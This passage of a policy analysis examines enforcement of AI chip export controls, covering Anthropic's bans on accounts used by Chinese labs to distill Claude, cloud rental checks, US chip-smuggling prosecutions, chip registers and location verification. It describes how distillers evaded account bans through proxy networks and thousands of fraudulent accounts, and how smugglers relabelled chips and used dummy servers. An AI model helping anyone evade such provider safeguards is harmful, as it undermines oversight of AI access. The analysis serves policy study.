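| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | 5,380 | Over 23 million | About 4,300, if both figures cover the same activity |

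The Alibaba figures come to about 26 exchanges per account per day over 45 days. A busy programmer could send that many, so an average account in the network might not have looked unusual. Anthropic says the pattern becomes clear when similar requests arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It linked accounts through shared payment methods, network addresses and the timing of requests, and it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. Data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic could therefore often name the firm behind the accounts, but it had answered millions of requests before it published those names.

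Banning the accounts one at a time did not end the activity. Anthropic wrote in February that a new account replaces each one it bans, and that one proxy network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which evaders had exploited most often. Moonshot's total still rose from the 3.4 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February to 23 million between May and July. Anthropic gave no dates for the earlier total, so the two figures do not give a growth rate, and better detection could explain part of the increase.

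There is no record of how much Moonshot or Alibaba would have collected without the bans. Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's work on such threats, told CNBC that the problem is very hard to stop completely but worth slowing. That is a fair reading of the figures, though Klein is responsible for the bans.

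Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and nobody has published an independent check of its counts. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and neither they nor Alibaba answered CNBC's later questions. Other evidence supports the general claim. According to the legal journal Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. In September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) cautions that Anthropic's figures do not measure how common the practice is in China.

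The evidence on Google is weaker. AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026) says that Google DeepMind is banning suspicious accounts, but it relies on two unnamed people quoted by another publication, The Information, and does not say how many accounts.

### From model accounts to rented chips

A cloud provider's tenant controls what the chips do and can train its own model, whereas an Anthropic customer receives answers from a model running on chips that Anthropic controls. This difference affects how easily each can recover from a ban.

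A developer can collect a model's answers through thousands of accounts and combine them afterwards. But training a large model requires hundreds or thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, so a tenant cannot spread the work across thousands of small accounts without slowing it badly. A tenant that loses a large cluster has to find another operator with enough free chips, agree a contract and move its data.

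A large tenant is also easy to notice. Northwestern Polytechnical's rental contracts for H200s work out at about 7,900 yuan per chip per month. At that price, 2,000 chips would cost about 15.8 million yuan ($2.3 million) a month. An operator has good reason to meet a customer of that size and check its finances before signing. Anthropic's figures therefore probably overstate how easily a developer could replace a large cloud account. They are more reliable for small rentals and for work that is easy to divide, such as running trained models.

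The use of intermediaries carries over more directly to rented chips. Anthropic alleges that MiniMax ran a proxy service through an undisclosed shell company, and a shell company could also sign a contract to rent chips. A cloud provider that checked only the company's registration would not discover that MiniMax was behind it. Anyone who has a model's answers can also sell copies of them, which is not possible with rented chips. Free Press Journal reports Anthropic's claim that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors. A ban on SenseTime's own accounts would not have stopped such purchases.

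Cloud providers may also find it harder to recognise a barred customer. Anthropic could compare what different accounts asked its models to do. A cloud provider knows how many chips a tenant uses, how they are connected and how long they run, but may not know what the tenant is computing. Some providers sell "confidential" computing, which makes it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data.

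### Speed, precision and privacy

The main advantage of acting against an account is speed. Egan and Heim point out that a government cannot take back a chip after export, but a provider can suspend access to it at any time. DayOne, by comparison, reportedly expected to need up to 90 days to end Speedmatrix's lease. Banning an account does not recover a model that the tenant has already trained and copied elsewhere, so a ban is most useful during training.

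An account-level measure can also be more precise than one against an operator. Evicting Speedmatrix would cut off all of its customers, whereas Speedmatrix could close one tenant's account and continue to serve the rest. It could even let a tenant keep a few chips but refuse it a large cluster. This precision disappears when the account belongs to a reseller. The 20,000-account network mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, who would have lost access too. It is unclear whether these customers had done anything wrong beyond using an unauthorised service.

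A provider that can't tell its customers apart may have to cut off all of them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models over fears that China and other countries could exploit them. Kundu reports that Anthropic then disabled public access to both models worldwide while it waited for clarification.

Identity checks reduce that problem but leave providers holding sensitive information. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, this would include company owners' home addresses and identity numbers. They argued that providers would not need to read customers' code or data, because they could apply the threshold using the number and type of chips. But the number and type of chips would not reliably show whether a customer was training a new model or running an old one.

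The search for hidden users can be even more intrusive. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly passed its customers' questions to Claude, which put those people's information on Anthropic's servers without their knowledge. One question, about the behaviour of a person tracked by cameras in Chengdu, came from a user who Anthropic judged was probably affiliated with China's military. Investigators may value such information, but it comes from users who thought they were talking to Moonshot.

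Banking gives some idea of what identity checks would cost. Financial institutions in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion preventing financial crime in 2022. A scheme for a few large cloud providers would cost far less, but providers would probably neglect it without penalties. Egan and Heim note that few banks complied with the American reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, when regulators did not enforce them. They add that reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston.

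### Sharing information between providers

A customer banned by one provider can apply to another. An account number identifies a customer only to the company that issued it, whereas every crypto exchange can see a wallet address. Providers would have to share other details to recognise a banned customer, and they have no common list of barred customers. Anthropic says it shares technical clues with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities. Egan and Heim warn that antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors, and asked the government to publish guidance on what the law allows. The 2024 proposal would have allowed providers to share information about threats, but only as far as other laws permitted.

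A government list would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because each provider would check its own customers against it. The Entity List already does this for names, aliases and business addresses, but it would not have connected most of the accounts in Anthropic's reports, which Anthropic linked through payment methods, network addresses and timing. Publishing those details would warn the evaders and could expose innocent people who used the same payment service or network. BIS could instead give the details to providers in confidence, but a customer refused service because of a secret list would find it much harder to discover and correct a mistake.

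## Smuggling prosecutions: what serial numbers did and did not reveal

A chip's serial number is harder to replace than a cloud account. American criminal cases from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how useful that number is. In several cases, smugglers allegedly tampered with the labels on AI hardware, and investigators had to work out what the hardware was.

Much of the evidence is still unproved. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, admitted their offences by pleading guilty in October 2025, and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker in the case involving the server maker Supermicro, did the same a year later. The claims below about the other defendants are allegations from prosecutors' complaints and indictments.

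| Case | Hardware | Buyer or user on paper | Route | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas | H100 and H200 chips worth at least $160 million, including attempted exports | Hao Global | Singapore and Malaysia to China and Hong Kong | Owner and company pleaded guilty |
| New Jersey warehouse | Chips, boards and servers worth $30.3 million | Customers in the US, Taiwan or Thailand | US warehouses; agents stopped this load | Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong charged |
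| Supermicro servers | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million diverted | A company in South-east Asia | Taiwan, South-east Asia, China | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one fugitive |
| Earthmade, California | Servers and other hardware worth more than $300 million | Customers in Malaysia and Singapore | Malaysia and Singapore to China | Greg Lui charged |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100 chips exported, 50 H200s stopped | Janford Realtor | Malaysia and Thailand to China | Four people charged |

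### Relabelled chips

Hao Global had been inactive for almost ten years when Hsu began buying Nvidia chips through it in October 2024. According to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*, he worked from a vacant office suite and bought from a supplier in North Carolina. He acknowledged in writing that regulated goods could not leave the country without a licence. The chips in his first sale, worth $10.8 million, went to Singapore and then Hong Kong with papers that described them as "Computer Servers". KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that the US attorney in Houston called Hao Global a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources". More than $50 million in wire transfers from China paid for the purchases.

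The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* gives a total of $160 million for the chips that Hsu exported or tried to export. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China, but CyberScoop, citing the plea agreement, describes the whole $160 million as sales to Chinese businesses. In February 2025, agents stopped one shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta.

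Hsu's case was part of Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation that also led to charges against Benlin Yuan, who runs the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, and Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York. Fox (2025), a BIS special agent, gives the fullest account of the relabelling in *Criminal Complaint*. Straw purchasers, who buy on someone else's behalf, allegedly ordered chips for customers who would not need an export licence and had them delivered to American warehouses.

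On May 12, 2025, an undercover agent watched two workers in a New Jersey warehouse cover Nvidia's product codes with labels bearing the name "SANDKYAN", a brand that agents believe does not exist. One worker said the change was for "export purposes". By the next day the boxes also had labels that described the contents as an "Adapter Group" made in Taiwan, with new product numbers, serial numbers and QR codes. The smugglers had made up the serial numbers, so checking them against a list of barred chips would have found no match.

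Agents removed the goods, and the owners concluded that the undercover agent had stolen them. The owners offered $1 million to get them back but wanted to inspect them first. Six inspectors, at least four from Yuan's company, brought an inventory and photographs of both the Nvidia labels and the altered boards, and opened every box. The false labels evidently caused the owners problems too, since they needed their own record of what was underneath.

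BIS then took the goods openly and drew up an inventory, which included 91 H200 baseboards and 20 A100 baseboards. A baseboard is a circuit board that carries eight chips, so these held 888 chips in total. BIS also found 31 servers, 14 boxes of H200 units with unknown specifications, and 23 more baseboards whose part and model the agents could not determine because someone had altered the labels. Changing a label doesn't alter a number that the manufacturer has fused into the silicon, but an inspector can't read that number by looking at the outside.

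A second, smaller shipment began in Yuan's office. On instructions from an alleged conspirator, an employee who was secretly helping investigators removed the Nvidia labels from 85 A100 chips and handed the labels to agents. Agents followed the boxes to another New Jersey warehouse, where the new labels read "Contactor controllers" and the packing slip listed a German company as the recipient. One of the alleged conspirators had registered that company at the German consulate in China, using his Chinese passport. Agents visited the warehouse on June 3, and by June 6 the chips had new papers and a new recipient in Taipei.

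### Stand-in servers

The largest case concerns servers from Supermicro, a California company. Prosecutors have not accused the company or named it, but Fortune (2026) identifies it as the US manufacturer in the case. Prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and the broker Sun.

According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang told executives of a company in South-east Asia to order the servers as if for the company's own use. Supermicro often assembled them in the United States and sent them through its facilities in Taiwan. After delivery, a logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The South-east Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth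 went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Prosecutors have not named the final customer in the charges. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the servers went through a Thai company to Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

Supermicro's compliance staff had to approve the orders and later wanted to see the machines. The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working replicas, and showed some of them to Supermicro's auditors in August 2025. They allegedly reused some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department check. Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates that check to December 2025 and describes it as a post-shipment verification, a visit to confirm that exported goods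 are where the buyer said they would be.

Before the check, security cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, which they attached to the dummies and their boxes. Tom's Hardware says the numbers came from the real servers. The stickers could therefore have matched Supermicro's sales records while the chips were in China. Swapping the stickers would also let one dummy stand in for different servers at different inspections.

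Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea does not prove the case against Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty and whose trial was set for November 2, 2026. Chang remains a fugitive.

Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said on November 13 that it was also investigating, looking into possible false declarations over server purchases, and that Supermicro had given it only limited cooperation, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. Supermicro says it has been responsive. It also says that Megaspeed was never its customer, according to The Straits Times' *US probes if Alice Huang helped smuggle Super Micro products*.

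A Taiwanese case shows that a check before delivery can also fail. Supermicro sold 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips to a Taiwanese company, and in September 2025 both Nvidia and Supermicro sent inspectors to the data centre where the buyer planned to install them. Prosecutors say the buyer had passed off a price quotation as a lease and that the space it had arranged could not have supported 130 such machines, UDN reports. They also say that a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan branch knew about the quotation and let Nvidia's inspectors believe all was in order. One of the accused, a project manager at the hosting company, denies any crime. The last 56 servers were due to leave for Japan when Taiwanese customs demanded an export permit, and a forged application exposed the scheme.

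### Servers declared for Malaysia

Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer near Los Angeles, allegedly gave manufacturers documents naming users in Malaysia and Singapore, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). Exports to those countries did not require a licence at the time, so he would have had no need to disguise the goods when they left the United States. Freight companies then sent the servers on. For one order of 27 servers with H100 chips, priced at about $7.6 million, the packing list showed a shipment to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged conspirator emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China. Earthmade received more than $176 million in 2024 from two shipping companies based in Malaysia.

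In the Florida case, the Justice Department announced charges against four people in *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. The company at the centre of the case, Janford Realtor, was named like a property business. Dennis (2026) reports in *Four DOJ Cases Trace Nvidia Chip Smuggling to China* that it received $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. Other cases allegedly involved similar routes. The Justice Department (2025) accused two Chinese nationals of sending chips through Malaysia. In *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, it alleges that three people sought chips from a Californian hardware company to ship through Thailand.

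### Would a list have stopped these sales?

A list of barred serial numbers would probably not have stopped the first sale in any of these cases. The chips came from ordinary manufacturers and retailers, and officials had no reason to bar them until they learned of the diversion. By then many of the chips had left. A barred number could still matter later if the holder in China tried to resell the chip abroad or get it repaired. This would work only if whoever handled the chip read the number from the chip itself.

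Serial numbers are more useful for tracing. In the New Jersey warehouse, the only papers showing where the goods came from were one invoice and two bills of lading, and two of these three documents were recovered from discarded packaging. They pointed to an Australian buyer and a Massachusetts retailer but covered only some of the goods. If manufacturers and resellers had recorded which chip went to which customer, agents could have looked up every board with a readable serial number. In the Earthmade case, such records could show whether 27 particular servers found in China were the ones on the purchase order. Shareholders suing Supermicro claim that serial numbers have already connected hardware to people inside the company. According to ServerNews' *Акционеры подали иск против Supermicro*, they allege that a former executive corresponded about chips, identified by number, that later went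 to China. Supermicro denies that she took part in allocating chips, and no court has ruled on the claim.

Investigators seem to have relied mostly on witnesses and records. A logistics company's representative told them about the pallets in New Jersey, and an employee tipped them off about the chips in Virginia. The Earthmade indictment cites emails and bank records, and the Supermicro charges draw on encrypted messages and camera footage. None of these public accounts describes an investigation that began with a suspicious serial number, though serial numbers may have played a larger part than the accounts show, since prosecutors do not publish all their evidence.

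Listing the buyer would have worked in some cases and failed in others. The strongest case for it is the South-east Asian company in the Supermicro case. The company ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers under one name, and once it was listed, Supermicro's compliance staff would have had to refuse any order that lacked a licence. Liaw and Chang could have looked for a replacement, but a new company would have had to explain why it suddenly needed so many servers. BIS would also have needed to suspect the company early enough, and the false records and dummies would have made that harder.

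Adding Hao Global to the Entity List would have done little, because the list restricts exports and Hsu bought the chips inside the United States. The North Carolina supplier could still have sold to him. Listing Janford Realtor would have done little for the same reason. Before his first purchase, Hsu's company also had no trading record that might have led anyone to list it.

The Hong Kong logistics company behind much of the Gatekeeper trade would have been a better target. Fox says it had been part of the conspiracy since at least November 2023. A bill of lading from March 2025 gave its real name as the recipient of 23 "Sandkyan" items, so if it had been on the Entity List, a freight company that checked the name would have found it. But after one refused shipment, the smugglers would probably have put a different company on the papers, as they allegedly did in three days with the 85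 A100s.

The November 2026 licence requirement for Malaysia and Singapore would have mattered more in the Earthmade case than listing any single buyer, because BIS would have seen the declared users before the servers left.

### How many chips the cases account for

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved, because the most successful schemes left no court records. Dennis adds up four of the cases and arrives at roughly $974 million in diverted hardware, but that sum combines goods that reached China, goods that Hsu only tried to export, and, for Janford Realtor, wire payments.

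The charges do allow a rough count of the chips in the same four schemes. The Earthmade order works out at about $281,000 per server, or $35,000 per chip if each server held eight. Supermicro's servers contained newer chips, which may have cost more, so the low estimate below doubles that price. The high estimate for the Supermicro case assumes that everything the South-east Asian company bought went to China. That would fit with the thousands of dummies but goes beyond the $510 million that prosecutors specify.

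| Case | Value used | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | $510 million (low) or $2.5 billion (high) | 7,200 chips | 71,100 chips |
| Earthmade | $300 million | 8,500 chips | 8,500 chips |
| Hao Global | $50 million | 1,400 chips | 1,400 chips |
| Janford Realtor | Number given in the case | 400 chips | 400 chips |
| Total | | 17,500 chips | 81,400 chips |

These figures depend on the allegations and prices being accurate. Earthmade also sold A100s, which cost far less than H100s, so its true number of chips could be higher, or lower if the $300 million includes other equipment. The total excludes the Taiwanese case, undetected schemes, and purchases by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, which are the subject of the unconfirmed claim in the South China Morning Post about hundreds of thousands of chips. Even so, 17,500 H100s would have about 23 times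 the computing power at which the November rule requires a licence for a data centre. Smuggling on that scale could supply a large AI developer if one customer received most of the chips.

Nvidia has argued that smuggled chips are of limited use. Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* reports company spokesman John Rizzo as saying that Nvidia tracks sales of even its older chips on the secondary market, that smuggling is extremely difficult and risky for something as complex as a data centre, and that Nvidia provides no support or repairs for restricted products. Losing access to repairs is a disadvantage for the holder, and Nvidia could enforce the refusal better by serial number than by customer name. But the Supermicro charges concern large quantities of complete servers, which are much easier to build a data centre from than loose chips.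 The Taiwanese case also casts some doubt on how well Nvidia's checks work when one of its own managers wants the sale to go through.

### Who does the checking

BIS is responsible for post-shipment checks and shares criminal investigations with other agencies. Dennis describes it as running on a fraction of the money involved in the trade it polices. In the New Jersey seizure, agents took about three weeks to interview the logistics company, send in an undercover officer, negotiate the $1 million payment, watch the owners' inspection and move the goods into storage. They then traced the 85 A100s separately and opened 26 boxes by hand to confirm the contents. BIS's Dallas office, Homeland Security Investigations and two FBI field offices worked on Operation Gatekeeper. The detained hardware was worth about 1% of what the South-east Asian company bought from Supermicro.

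Penalties could partly make up for a shortage of inspectors by deterring smugglers, although sentences can be far below the maximum. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison. In June 2026, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips to China unlawfully (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

At the two prices used above, $2.5 billion buys between 4,400 and 8,900 servers. If an inspector needed ten minutes to open each one, switch it on and read the chips' serial numbers, checking them all would take between 18 and 37 working weeks. A random sample would be much quicker. If a tenth of the servers in a large warehouse were dummies, testing 44 chosen at random would give a 99% chance of finding at least one dummy. In the Supermicro case, where the replicas did not work at all, switching on a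 handful might have been enough.

BIS would still have to inspect before the chips left. Prosecutors say the $510 million worth of servers had left for China by mid-May 2025. Supermicro's auditors visited the warehouse in August and the Commerce Department visited in December, so even a perfect inspection would have been too late to find the chips there.

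## A register of AI chips: how a list of barred serial numbers would work

No government is known to sanction individual AI chips. The American lists name companies, people and addresses. A list of barred chips would first need a register of all chips, which researchers still treat as a proposal. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) explains that after a chip has been exported, there is no way to know where it is or who owns it. To list a chip, officials would need its serial number and some reason to think it had been diverted, whereas they can list a company on suspicion.

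Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system for checking that nobody used large numbers of chips to train AI models in breach of agreed rules. Most of the design concerns inspecting training runs. A developer could avoid inspection by secretly amassing chips, so Shavit also proposed monitoring the chip supply chain. The research group Convergence Analysis then considered a policy the United States could adopt alone. Under the policy in its report, *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, BIS would require companies to register high-end chips at manufacture and report each change of owner. Later designs mostly adapt the idea to international agreements. They concentrate on the register itself, so the last steps described below, in which a missing chip goes on a barred list and loses services, extend these proposals.

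### From the factory to the barred list

The manufacturer would give each chip a number and send it to the register. Few companies would have to do this. Convergence Analysis counted two or three American vendors, and Nvidia and AMD held more than 95% of the market. Evaders would struggle to make unregistered chips in secret. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) considers it very difficult to build a factory for untraced "ghost chips" anywhere near the state of the art.

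The vendor would next record the first buyer, and the server maker would record which chips went into which server. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a central database of serial numbers, past owners, declared uses and transfers. Both the seller and the buyer should report each transfer, because otherwise a smuggler could claim to have sold chips to a company that never received them. A front company could still confirm a false sale, so the register would also need identity checks on owners, which would have the same weaknesses as the checks on cloud customers.

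Inspectors would then compare the register with the machines. A chip that its holder cannot produce may have been smuggled, but it may also have broken down or moved to another building. The holder should therefore have a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to explain before the regulator marks the chip as missing and adds its number to the barred list. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes holding the last recorded owner responsible for a diverted chip. That would give owners a reason to report sales promptly and choose buyers carefully.

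Barring a chip's serial number would work by restricting the people who later handle it. The law could forbid them to repair the chip, buy it, house it in a data centre or supply new firmware, the low-level software that runs it. These bans would have little effect at first on a data centre in China that already had working firmware and spare parts. Local repair shops and hosts would probably ignore an American list, as the universities' resellers did. The bans would matter more as the chips aged and the holder wanted to resell them abroad or send them back for repair.

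Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors a chip-tracking bill, plans stronger legislation that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A system would verify the licence before the chip could connect, so a barred chip would be useless unless its holder defeated the check.

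### What it takes to change a chip's identity

A chip can have three kinds of identifier, which differ in how hard they are to change and in who can check them.

| Identifier | What an evader needs to change it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | A new label | Anyone who can see the label |
| Number fused into the silicon | Laboratory equipment and access to the bare chip | An inspector with access to the circuit board |
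| Secret cryptographic key | A way to extract or replace the key | A remote server, if the chip is on and connected |

Printed serial numbers are the weakest kind, as the relabelled servers in the smuggling cases showed. Cankaya explains how fused numbers work in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*. At the factory, the manufacturer writes a number into the chip by permanently altering tiny fuses. The number typically records the production lot, the wafer (the silicon disc from which the chip was cut) and the chip's position on that wafer, and it stays with the chip through every sale. An inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board with an inexpensive adapter, without opening the chip's packaging.

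An evader can spoil a chip's serial number by blowing more fuses, but cannot restore a blown fuse. To write a number of their choice, they would have to strip off the packaging, rebuild the circuit with a focused ion beam and repackage the chip, and a laboratory might still detect the work. Few smugglers could do this to thousands of chips. Spoiling the number is easier, and a spoiled number would not match any on the barred list. Inspectors would therefore also need the full register, so they could treat any unknown or unreadable number as suspicious.

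A secret cryptographic key stored in a chip makes it possible to check the chip's identity remotely. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the server verifies the signature with a matching public key. The random number changes each time, so an old answer can't be reused, and someone who copies the chip's serial number still lacks the key. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), advanced AI chips already contain unique cryptographic identifiers that can support such checks.

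The records need protection too, since an employee helping smugglers could delete chips from the manufacturer's database. Cankaya thinks TSMC almost certainly has a record of every AI chip it has made and suggests that the company publish a cryptographic fingerprint of that record. Any later change to an entry would produce a different fingerprint, but the fingerprint itself would not reveal any serial numbers. Publishing it would help establish which chips exist, though not where they went.

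### Checking a random sample

Suppose that an operator has registered 10,000 chips and that 500 of them, or 5%, are gone. An inspector picks 60 numbers at random and asks to see those chips. Each pick has a 95% chance of falling on a chip that is still there, so the chance that all 60 are there is about

0.95^60 ≈ 0.046.

The chance of finding at least one missing chip is therefore about 95%. It would be almost the same for 100,000 chips with 5,000 missing, because it depends mainly on the share of chips that are missing. The table shows how quickly the chance falls when fewer chips are missing.

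| Chips missing out of 10,000 | Chance that 60 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95% | 59 |
| 100 | 45% | 294 |
| 10 | 6% | 2,588 |

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that random audits would probably be enough because training a leading model takes many chips. The arithmetic supports this when many chips are diverted from a single operator. But smugglers could get 2,000 chips by taking 100 from each of 20 such operators, and a check of 60 chips at any one of them would more likely than not find nothing wrong.

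The calculation assumes that the register is accurate, the inspector chooses the numbers and the operator cannot prepare. An operator with several sites must not be able to move chips from one to another between visits. The inspector must also read the fused number or test the key, because a dummy chip with the right sticker would otherwise be counted as present.

The inspector must also pick chips independently, but eight chips usually share a server. If smugglers removed whole servers and the inspector saved time by opening only eight servers and checking all 64 chips, the chance of finding a gap would fall to about 34%, so the inspector should spread the 60 checks over as many servers as possible.

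A sample gives only a rough estimate of how many chips are missing. If 500 were missing, the inspector would find three on average. But finding three missing in a sample of 60 is also compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with anything from about 1% to 14% of the whole stock being missing, or roughly 100 to 1,400 chips. The sample also identifies only the missing chips within it, so the regulator would have to follow a failed check with a full inventory to put the others on a barred list. Neither the sample nor the inventory would include chips that nobody ever registered.

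Remote checks could avoid most of this work. A server can challenge all 10,000 chips every day, and inspectors would need to visit only the sites where chips did not respond.

### Locating a chip by network delay

A signed answer shows that a chip is running, but not where. In location verification, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the challenge and times the reply. The delay gives an estimate of the chip's distance, and measurements from several landmarks narrow down its position, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes. Brass and Aarne proposed the method in 2024, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026).

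Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of a round trip means at most 100 kilometres of distance. If a landmark in Johor receives a chip's answer in 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. The holder can delay an answer to make a chip seem farther away but cannot make the signal travel faster. The method is therefore better at proving that a chip is near a permitted place than that it is in a forbidden one.

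A smuggler could make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Johor by extracting its key and installing it in a device in Johor. Relaying the challenge through a computer in Johor would not work, because the message would still have to reach the chip in Shenzhen and return. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports a warning that opponents with enough money and skill could fake a chip's location.

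The same article cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not one data centre from its neighbour. It might not always distinguish Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait. The method also doesn't show who is using a chip, so the chips that Speedmatrix allegedly ran in Johor for Alibaba could all have passed the location check.

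A missing response is the hardest result to interpret, because the chip may be in China, in a warehouse or behind a strict firewall. The regulator would need a register to know that a response was due, and could then ask the last recorded owner to produce the chip.

### The Chip Security Act

A bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require some form of tracking for exported AI chips. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland reports that in early December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, with few changes to the Act's text. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

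The committee's version leaves most of the design to Commerce. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critical reading by a blogger without legal training, quotes the main provisions. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether a chip has been diverted. Network location checks and periodic audits at the buyer's site would both qualify. Within the same year, Commerce would also have to write a rule requiring a report to BIS whenever there was evidence of tampering or a mechanism could not confirm that a chip had stayed out of forbidden countries.

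Those reports could supply the serial numbers for a list of barred chips, though the bill's known terms do not include such a list. The bill would also allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip, which would come close to a register.

Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so operators could prepare for them. The objection is sound, since the sampling arithmetic only works if operators can't predict the visits. Commerce could still require random visits, however. Rehman also criticises the deadlines. If the bill becomes law in December 2026, the basic mechanisms might not be compulsory until December 2027. Commerce would then have until December 2028 to assess stronger ones and up to two more years to require them.

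The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, wrote in March 2026 that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the opposite. He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. Nvidia's later actions give his account some support.

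### Nvidia's location software

When Foster was preparing his proposal in 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had publicly claimed it could not track its products after sale. That December, Nvidia announced an optional monitoring service, now called Fleet Intelligence. On November 30, 2026, three days before its chief executive testified in the Senate, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software.

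The customer installs a program on each server to send data about the chips to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. The Decoder reports that the software estimates location from network delay. The software can also check a chip's identity and firmware by having the chip sign measurements of its state. Nvidia's technical description says that these checks run daily or on demand, but only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The service monitors the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, without these checks, and does not support the still older A100 at all. Most of the chips named in the smuggling prosecutions therefore could not have had their identity checked this way.

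Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia has not said how many chips it has sold in total, when the new requirement starts or which models the requirement covers. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says that Nvidia has announced no penalties for customers that refuse. Nvidia could stop supplying them, which would matter most to a neocloud that wants newer chips.

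Accounts also differ on how much Nvidia will learn. The Standard's *Nvidia to deploy tracking tech, appoint security executives to tighten chip oversight* says the system lets customers verify their hardware for BIS audits. TechCrunch, quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*, reports that it does not provide data directly to Nvidia and cannot find smuggled chips by itself. A smuggler would not install the software, so it can provide evidence of diversion only if someone compares the chips that report through it with those Nvidia sold, and no one has said publicly who will do that.

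A recent case suggests how useful sales records can be. On the day of Nvidia's announcement, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said that Blackwell servers reportedly found in Shanghai were units it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. Gigabyte named that first destination after the servers turned up, but a register could have prompted questions to the customer earlier if an inspector had asked to see them.

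### Objections to a register

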